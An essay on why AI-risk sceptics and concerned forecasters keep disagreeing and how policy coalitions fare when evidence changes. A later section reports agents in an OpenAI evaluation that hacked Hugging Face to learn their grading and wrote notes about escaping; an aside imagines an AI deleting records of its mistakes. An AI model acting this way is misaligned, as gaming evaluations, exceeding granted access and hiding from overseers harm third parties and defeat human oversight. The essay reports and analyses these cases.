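The sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI, and most of them later questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's position and then look for cruxes. Most of the remaining discussion was on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if people became combative. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

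| Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

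Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well either. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The arguments that the sceptics and the concerned group each wrote for the other side closely matched the ones that side wrote for itself. A few participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

But the project may make people look more stubborn than they are. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through a tournament where people tried to persuade one another about the same risk. Anyone persuaded by those arguments would not have qualified as a sceptic. Scholars report more movement after their own adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had updated their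 beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. However, it is easier to say that both sides moved a little towards the middle than to write down a new probability.

### What the two groups disagreed about

The main question was factual, and the sceptics didn't seem to care less about catastrophe than the other group. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy, because both were "too damn high". The project didn't measure values, so these remarks don't prove that the two groups shared the same values, but they do show that at least some of the sceptics weren't sceptical about policy.

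The gap between the groups depended heavily on the event. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For an event that kills more than 60% of humanity, the medians were 32% and 1%, a ratio of 32. Under Ruth's invented figures, the reporting duty was worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe was above 0.5%. If that threshold applied to both events, the median sceptic would have reason to vote for the duty when considering the deaths of most people, but not when considering only existential catastrophe.

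The groups were even closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives.

| Chance of at least one of these outcomes | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

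(The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute is about when things will go wrong. Both the concerned participants and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI will surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that societies might choose not to deploy very powerful AI.

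Values matter more once the dispute is about timing. Two people who both expect the danger in the 2400s could still disagree about how much to spend on it today. More evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the present generation owes to people who will live centuries from now.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for prediction and wanted real demonstrations of danger.

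Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a similar pattern in the institute's earlier tournament. Experts and superforecasters used clear past data well where it existed, as with global warming, and made similar forecasts. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered disease, or a catastrophe from AI.

How far to trust a long theoretical argument is a question about how people should form beliefs when they have no track record to go on. It is neither a moral question nor an ordinary factual one. In principle, decades of forecasts could show whether trusting or distrusting such arguments works better. Until then, people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

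### The search for a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each of the 33, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The best candidate was whether METR, or a similar organisation, will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. To measure its effect, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and looked at the pair in the middle. They gave these two the aliases Blake and Yael.

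| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of the finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22% and used that to weight the two possible gaps. On average, learning the answer should shrink the gap by about one percentage point, or 5%.

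So resolving even the best crux would leave about 95% of the disagreement. Bad news would also move Blake's and Yael's estimates further apart, since Yael would react more strongly. In the earlier model, Blake treats such a finding as evidence of about 1.1 to one in favour of catastrophe, and Yael as about 1.5 to one. Raising the median sceptic's final estimate to the concerned group's would take evidence of about 200 to one.

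The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that people who disagree this much probably have no single decisive crux, because they would already disagree less if they had one. I don't think that follows. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it a 44% chance. They disagree widely now but would agree almost completely once they knew whether that growth had happened. The collaboration found no such question, which suggests that the sceptics and the concerned participants, unlike Alice and Bob, disagree about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be as well as whether it will arrive.

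The sceptics could expect their estimates to change little and still respond to alarming evidence. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it above 1%, because their present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future ones.

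For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For the sceptics, this meant whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of AI causing extinction at 5% or more, and for the concerned group, whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about researchers, seven would not change their own forecasts at all if the researchers halved their estimates.

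Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important new information had appeared. This is a sensible way to use other people's judgment, but it makes a coalition less predictable, because the coalition may contain far fewer independent opinions than members. Opponents' arguments may have little effect for years, and then a handful of respected people could change their minds and bring many allies with them.

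The participants also disagreed about what some evidence would mean. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried about AI if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought growth this fast would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would mainly show that the AI was very powerful. The concerned group split six to five, so this wasn't a dispute between the two camps.

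### What later forecasts showed

The institute's earlier tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster put those chances at 2.13% and 0.38%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), extensive debate did little to bring the two groups closer.

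The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, three years after the tournament. It finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the early results don't show which group to trust about 2100.

Evidence can also show that both sides were wrong. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters were further off, but a sceptic could accept that AI had learned mathematics faster than expected and still see no reason to think it would kill anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic growth were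 both surprisingly weak cruxes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel gives a better idea of how individuals change their minds, because its members have answered the same question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

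| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Both groups now expect AI to matter more, and the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The Bayesian model predicts roughly this result when two groups see the same evidence and interpret it the same way.

About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. One point on the scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so someone could stay within it and still change their view of AI considerably.

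The evidence is also arriving quickly. In the same survey, the panelists predicted the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

This doesn't show that forecasts of catastrophe are converging. The scale measures how important AI will be, not whether its effects will be good. In 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% in the tournament. The institute asked a different group of experts this time, so the lower figure may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

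### Whether the unworried simply know less

If people disagree because some of them haven't heard the arguments, education should reduce the disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Those least familiar with the concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe.

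Field thinks the lack of familiarity influences how people assess the risk, but the influence could also run the other way. People who already suspect that AI is dangerous will probably read more about AI safety than people who think the idea is silly. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

The adversarial collaboration is a partial test. Its sceptics read the material, questioned safety experts and could explain the other side's arguments, but their median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The typical machine-learning researcher has never spent 80 hours on the subject, so unfamiliarity may explain much of their disagreement with safety researchers, but it can't explain the difference between Blake and Yael.

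Field also found that the experts fell into two camps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one camp as seeing AI as a controllable tool and giving catastrophe a low probability, and the other as seeing it as an uncontrollable agent and giving catastrophe a high probability. Some of the institute's sceptics similarly expected AI to remain more like a tool and to affect the world much as the internet has.

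These two pictures of what AI is are factual enough for evidence to bear on them, but they also influence how people interpret it. Suppose an AI system deletes the record of its own mistakes. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably blame careless instructions and ask the engineers to fix them, while someone who thinks of it as an agent may see an attempt to hide something. Both would want the company to report the incident within fifteen days, and both could read the report without changing their view of AI.

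### Forecasters who changed their minds

Some well-known forecasters have revised their forecasts substantially. The *AI 2027* team lengthened their timelines in 2025, then shortened them in 2026, when METR's estimate led them to move their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher at least a year earlier.

People who take evidence seriously should revise their views in both directions as it changes. But these revisions make a coalition nervous, because a policy that looked urgent one year could look premature the next and urgent again the year after.

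But these forecasts were about when powerful AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how dangerous it will be. In both the institute's tournament and its adversarial collaboration, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI progress and still disagreed about the risk of extinction. A benchmark result is much stronger evidence about capability than about whether a more capable system would try to harm people, or whether people could stop it.

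Readers may change their minds more easily than forecasters do. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some readers moved towards the view that Narayanan and Kapoor had defended in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two gained support, but they called it "strange" that a single release had caused the shift.

They had a point, because their thesis concerns how AI will spread through the economy over decades, and one disappointing model is weak evidence about that. Suppose such a release is twice as likely if progress will be gradual as if it will be explosive. A reader who began at 50% should then put the chance of gradual progress at 67%, and be ready to return to 50% after an impressive release that is equally strong evidence for explosive progress. Someone who went from 50% to near certainty would have overreacted.

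They say their thesis would be harder to defend if AI learned to improve itself. Whether that happens is a much better test of the thesis than whether a new product lives up to its publicity.

### Correcting a belief and changing a vote

Evidence has often had more effect in experiments on false beliefs than it had on the institute's participants. Researchers found that talking with an AI system that offered evidence tailored to a person's own version of a conspiracy theory substantially and durably reduced their belief in it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* shows that this also works when people think they are talking to a human. So the facts seem to account for much of the effect, and people who hold strange beliefs aren't as closed to evidence as many psychologists had assumed.

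There is less reason to expect the same effect on experts who disagree about AI. A conspiracy theorist may never have seen the specific evidence against the theory, and that evidence is usually overwhelming. Blake and Yael had already heard each other's best arguments, and nobody has evidence that would refute either of them.

These experiments measured people's beliefs, and a change in belief doesn't always change which policy someone supports. In the earlier model, Party A supports P as long as it puts the probability of catastrophe above 4%. Evidence that lowered its estimate from 20% to 5% wouldn't change its vote, but a small further drop to 3% would, and the coalition would end. Likewise, the sceptic who thought a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same response could move from the first estimate to the second and still support the same law.

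People's beliefs could change a lot on average without changing any votes, so researchers who want to know whether evidence will break up a coalition should ask people about the policy as well as the forecast, before and after they see the evidence.

### A disagreement that may last

The dispute over AI risk seems to be mostly about facts, but people's answers depend on assumptions that change slowly in response to new evidence. One such assumption is that the world usually changes gradually. People who believe this apply it to much more than AI. They have probably acquired the belief over a lifetime, and they can fully understand the case against it and still keep it. In these respects it resembles the moral and religious doctrines that Rawls had in mind, and it also fits his account of the burdens of judgment.

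If so, persuasion is less of a threat to a coalition between people like Blake and Yael than it is in the model of Party A and Party B. Neither is likely to change the other's forecast before the next vote. They can plan as if they will still disagree in five years, and design a law that both can accept for that long.

The AI dispute only partly resembles Rawls's case, because a sceptic who says that a METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold has named evidence that could appear by 2030.

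The agreement on policy can also end while the disagreement about facts lasts, because Party A can leave the coalition while it is still far more worried than Party B. During the eight weeks of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, the change that reassuring evidence of about 1.3 to one would produce. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, which takes evidence of 3.5 to one. Party A would leave after evidence of just over six to one, so two changes as large as that participant's would be more than enough. The gap between the participant and the median sceptic would still be very large.

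That participant's estimate fell partly because the public had begun to take AI seriously, which made it more likely that governments would coordinate to slow or stop research. People who become less worried because they expect good policies may mistakenly conclude that the policies are no longer necessary. Party A's vote should depend on how much risk there would be without P, so a low estimate that assumes P will stay in force is no reason to repeal P.

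Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive have shifted by years in response to a single report, but argument has moved well-informed people's estimates of its danger much less. Some members of a coalition who support a law because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 may leave in 2028 if none has appeared. Those who support it because they doubt that anyone can reliably control such a system will have no reason to leave, whichever year it arrives.

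Most of this evidence comes from experts and practised forecasters, not from the legislators and voters who decide policy. Legislators and voters have usually thought about AI for much less than 80 hours, and some may react to one product launch as the readers of Narayanan and Kapoor did. An agreement could therefore lose support among the people whose votes keep it in force, even if it stayed steady among those who understand the dispute best.

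## What happened to coalitions when the evidence changed

In the model of Party A and Party B, a coalition loses a member when evidence undermines that member's only reason for supporting the law, and the law survives if the remaining supporters have enough votes. Real coalitions are a rough check on this. A few cases can show that members do leave this way and what happened to the law afterwards, but not how often coalitions fail, because people tend to write about the ones where something dramatic happened.

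### The biofuel mandate

In December 2007, Congress required fuel companies to use more biofuel each year, rising to 36 billion gallons in 2022. Farm groups supported the mandate because it would raise the price of maize. Others wanted the country to import less oil. Some environmentalists hoped it would cut greenhouse gas emissions, since a growing crop absorbs the carbon dioxide that its fuel later releases. Each group relied on a different prediction about the mandate's effects.

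Timothy Searchinger and colleagues challenged the climate prediction within two months. Writing in *Science* in February 2008, they pointed out that when American farmers sell maize for fuel, farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland to grow the missing food, which releases carbon. Earlier calculations didn't include this carbon, and they showed maize ethanol producing about 20% less greenhouse gas than petrol. Searchinger and colleagues estimated that it would instead nearly double emissions over 30 years, and that the annual savings would take 167 years to offset the carbon released by clearing land.

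Some supporters turned against maize ethanol. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had promoted biofuels, campaigned to end a separate tax credit for it, which Congress let expire at the end of 2011. In 2010, Al Gore called his earlier support for ethanol a mistake. He admitted that he had paid particular attention to farmers in his home state of Tennessee and in Iowa because he was about to run for president.

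The mandate itself survived, even though fracking later weakened the argument about imported oil as well. One explanation is that the evidence stayed in dispute. In 2021, Scully and colleagues estimated that emissions from maize ethanol were 46% lower than those from petrol, while in 2022 Lark and colleagues estimated that they were at least 24% higher. Congress had also protected the industry from unfavourable findings. The 2007 law told regulators to count emissions from land clearing, but it exempted existing ethanol plants from the emissions standard.

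Economic interest seems to explain more. The economists Stephen Holland, Jonathan Hughes, Christopher Knittel and Nathan Parker estimated that many counties lost a little from the mandate and a few gained a great deal. In 2009, the House voted on a cap-and-trade bill that would have weakened the mandate. Among members whose districts had similar amounts to gain from cap-and-trade, those whose districts gained more from the mandate were less likely to vote for the bill.

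Some environmentalists left the coalition because of the new evidence, as the model predicts, but the climate studies gave maize farmers no reason to leave. The law remained, though many of the environmentalists no longer wanted it. Anyone who joins a coalition because of a forecast should consider whether they could repeal the resulting law if the forecast proved wrong.

### Shorter prison sentences

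The First Step Act of 2018 shortened some federal sentences and let many prisoners earn earlier release. It passed the Senate 87 to 12, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union and from conservative groups that usually oppose the ACLU. Many conservatives argued that long sentences cost too much and did little to prevent reoffending. Many progressives objected mainly to racial injustice, which is partly a moral reason, so the coalition's members differed over values as well as facts.

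In 2020, homicides in the US rose by nearly 30%, the largest annual increase on record. Some politicians turned against the law, but it stayed in force. Ron DeSantis, who had voted for an early version in the House, called it a "jailbreak bill" in 2023 and promised to seek its repeal. But he was then competing for the Republican nomination with Donald Trump, who had signed it.

Some states went further. In 2024, Louisiana reversed much of a package of criminal justice reforms it had passed with bipartisan support in 2017. Homicides were falling quickly across the country by 2024, but Louisiana had a new Republican governor who had campaigned on crime. If legislators had been responding only to the homicide figures, 2021, when homicides were high, would have been a more natural time to act.

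The figures were also weak evidence about sentencing. Homicides rose both in states that had shortened sentences and in states that hadn't, and the federal law affected few of the people who might commit murder. David Dagan and Steven Teles argue in *Prison Break*, a study of the conservative side of the coalition, that evidence hadn't been enough to bring conservatives into it either. In their account, conservatives listened once people they recognised as fellow conservatives vouched for reform. The case is therefore a poor test of whether evidence breaks coalitions, but it shows how readily party politics can break them.

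### The beliefs that hold coalitions together

Political scientists have used the advocacy coalition framework to study how coalitions respond when the evidence changes. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it to explain disputes that last a decade or more. They divided beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are very general values. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole policy area, and include judgements about how serious a problem is and what causes it. Secondary beliefs cover details such as budgets and the wording of a rule.

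Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies to agree on the policy core and to give up secondary beliefs first when the evidence went against them. They also expected the line-up of allies and opponents to stay fairly stable for about a decade. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this on groups that testified to Congress about offshore oil drilling, and Sabatier and Matthew Zafonte tested it on American car pollution policy from 1963 to 1989. Both studies found a good deal of stability, along with some defections.

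Ruth's and Tom's forecasts are judgements about how serious the problem is, so they belong to the policy core. The framework implies that neither will change their mind easily, but also that they aren't the sort of allies who stay together. Zafonte and Sabatier distinguished long-term coalitions from short-term ones "of convenience", and Ruth and Tom look more like the second. Researchers who identify coalitions by shared beliefs will also find it hard to learn how long people without shared beliefs can cooperate.

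### Longer AI forecasts and the same policies

The five writers who published their common ground in November 2025 had no law to defend, but they named specific policies, so anyone can check whether they still support them.

The evidence had changed before they wrote. GPT-5 had disappointed many people that August. According to a footnote to the essay in Asterisk, between April and November Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

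All three still wanted audits, transparency and the other shared policies. This makes sense because a delay of two to four years needn't change the chance of an eventual catastrophe. Someone who wants governments to prepare might even find the policies more attractive with a longer forecast, since they would have time to work.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Two months later, they and the other side agreed on policies without either side having to accept a compromise forecast.

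In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that people who see AI as normal and people who see it as abnormal still agreed on transparency, auditing and safe harbours for safety research. But Narayanan and Kapoor had not yet seen concrete federal action on any of these policies.

Watney gives a similar example in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He sees essentially no downside, on any view of the future, to a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for assessing AI. The center would need only about $84 million a year. He blames the lack of funding largely on inertia and politicians' other priorities. Until the summer of 2026, then, the main threat to the shared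 policies was that few politicians cared about them.

### One attack and several explanations

That changed in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did it to find out how they were being graded.

In September, Narayanan and Kapoor described two opposing reactions to the attack in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Most of the AI safety community saw a failure of alignment and expected worse incidents as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. Most cybersecurity practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

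This is the kind of disagreement about the meaning of evidence that can drive two sides further apart. It did make the argument about AI angrier. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treated the agents' notes to one another about escaping as a reason for urgent regulation, and described the hostile replies this view received on the social network Bluesky. But many people who rejected the alarming explanation still wanted companies to be stricter:

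- The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes with approval, objected to a viral description of the agents as "civilizations". He also thought the attack showed a need to "massively improve" evaluations and the closed environments in which companies run them.
- Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longstanding critics of environmental doom-mongering, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It still accepts that AI poses real risks that developers and governments must address.
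- Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of rogue agents could help OpenAI escape blame. They want investigators to look at how the company designed the agents' environment and at what its managers decided.

These are stronger versions of Tom's reason, since a large company had now lost control of its own software and damaged someone else's. He could support the reporting bill much more strongly without changing his forecast of catastrophe.

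With the earlier figures, suppose the attack persuades Party B that P will do twice as much near-term good as it thought, so that b rises from 5 to 10, but leaves its forecast of catastrophe at 0.5%. P is now worth 10.5 to Party B and costs 4. Suppose also that Party A treats the attack as three-to-one evidence in favour of catastrophe. Its probability rises from 20% to about 43%, which is just enough for it to prefer the stricter policy, Q. Party B still thinks Q costs about 14 more than it is worth. The attack has made Party B a more reliable supporter of P, but it has also given Party A a reason to ask for more than P.

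Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position roughly as Party B does. They admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now wanted policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they wanted standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

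They didn't adopt the other side's forecast. They thought the attack supported their view that dangerous behaviour would become visible gradually, because the agents were still far from causing serious harm and hid their traces badly. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI to transform the world over decades.

The attack exposed one strain in the two camps' shared support for alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor now argued that an extra dollar of company spending would do more good on control, meaning safeguards outside the AI system itself, than on alignment. The *AI 2027* team expected such safeguards to fail against superhuman AI. Both camps can still support both kinds of research in principle, but they would divide a limited budget differently.

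### What people meant by pacing

After the attack, many people in the industry began calling for companies to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for international cooperation. According to The Indian Express' *AI's dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against slowing down.

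The supporters had quite different things in mind. In August, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that the employees' petition was "very important". But when asked about slowing AI down, he said he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" (quoted in TheZvi, *AI #179 Part 2*). Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing because he thinks smoother progress will be faster in the end. Narayanan and Kapoor thought standards for company governance should be one of the main ways to pace the frontier.

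Agreement on pacing is therefore agreement on an abstraction, like general support for "safe AI". Someone who wants AI to arrive later and someone who wants it to arrive sooner can both use the word, but they will disagree as soon as a regulator has to set a speed. If Altman's company and the *AI 2027* team ever had to choose a date before which nobody may build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), their shared use of the word "pacing" wouldn't help them much.

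The White House accord of 29 September was more specific. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Meta and Nvidia signed it along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so companies that disagreed about slowing down all accepted auditors. One of the shared policies of November 2025 therefore seems to have gained support from people with opposite views. But the accord is weak evidence that these companies would accept a law, because it is voluntary and a company that changes its mind can easily leave.

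Some groups had already rejected voluntary measures. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk joined consumer, family and good-government groups in asking for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies.

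Unlike a fifteen-day reporting duty, the letter included the disputed forecast. The signatories declared that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and complained that companies had released products that endanger users. Ruth could have written the first statement and Tom the second. The letter can't show whether consumer groups had become more worried about catastrophe after the summer or had signed a sentence they cared little about because they liked the demands. Either way, a coalition that puts a forecast in its founding document gives its opponents something to quote if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

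### The demands for more

The people with the shortest forecasts did move on to stricter demands. Six authors from the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research on which the US and China would cooperate. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists measures that go well beyond the common ground of 2025:

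| | Both camps, November 2025 | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Companies disclose their safety measures and accept audits | Frontier training centres publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques | Still support transparency, audits and safe harbours |
| AI that rapidly improves itself | Governments watch for it | An international deal prohibits it | Researchers test regularly for progress towards it |
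| Speed of progress | No shared position | Superintelligence arrives around 2040 | Slowing down can buy time, but resilience comes first |

The first camp made its new demands before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack doesn't explain them. The Axios article appeared on 9 July, and OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The preference for an international agreement to slow progress was also older than the plan. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures blog, Marsh had already called such an agreement much better than the alternatives and promised a fuller plan in the coming months. He reported that most of the project's employees tentatively agreed with his post.

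So evidence didn't turn these forecasters from supporters of modest policies into supporters of stronger ones. Some of them probably wanted stronger policies all along and saw modest ones as a first step. Marsh recommended that the US and China first agree to be open about AI progress and to verify each other's large data centres. He thought this would lay the foundation for later deals without limiting only the US.

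People who oppose the later steps may then become suspicious of the first one, as Party D was when it feared that P would lead to Q. Narayanan and Kapoor have a version of this worry. In May they asked people who want governments to restrict the release of AI models to say where they would stop, and warned that the demands would otherwise keep growing as AI improved. Their warning was about licences and restrictions, and they still supported transparency. But the *AI 2027* team now includes publishing a company's training methods in its idea of transparency, so a supporter of ordinary disclosure might reasonably want to know which kind a bill would lead to.

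The two camps have also diverged on what to do about AI that improves itself. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards such AI. They take the possibility seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most such forecasts, and they want early warning if they are wrong. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers produced by AI agents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also criticised people who treat slower progress as the main safeguard, which is a fair description of Plan A. Their priority was resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it.

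In 2025, all five writers thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. About a year later, the *AI 2027* team probably no longer believes this, since it now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and much faster progress after that. The writers' agreement on policies lasted longer because they had argued for those policies on grounds that didn't depend on that prediction.

Timelines also don't divide people as neatly as the two camps suggest. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* says superintelligence could arrive sooner rather than later, but rejects Plan A as economically absurd. Plan A's scenario has the economy growing by an average of 100% a year through 2037 while employment falls to 12%. Amodei gives human extinction a much higher probability than most experts do, yet the law his company, Anthropic, proposed is milder in some respects than what the consumer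 groups wanted. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and the bill would override some state laws on evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's interests may explain part of the difference, since it would have to obey whatever law Congress passed, and the biofuel case is a reason to consider that possibility.

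### The policy in Congress

Members of Congress responded to the summer's events with proposals of very different strength. By mid-September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The House version would also stop companies from training advanced systems until a new government department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions went to committee.

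The attack therefore seems to have increased support for both P and Q. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that Democrats and Republicans both support bills that would require developers of the most advanced AI to have a framework for managing risk. Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers from both parties had formed a new group. Support for a ban is much narrower.

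Another coalition formed around data centres. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them in the November elections. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. A neighbour worried about electricity bills and a campaigner worried about extinction can both vote against the same data centre. But the neighbour would have no reason to object if the company paid for its own power, and the campaigner would have none if the data centre only ran harmless software. Some of their agreement will probably disappear once a developer makes a good offer on electricity.

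The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), this hasn't settled even the modest question of whether Congress should have a special committee on AI, which Marsh had recommended as an early priority. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Their objection doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive, and test results from AI companies are unlikely to remove it.

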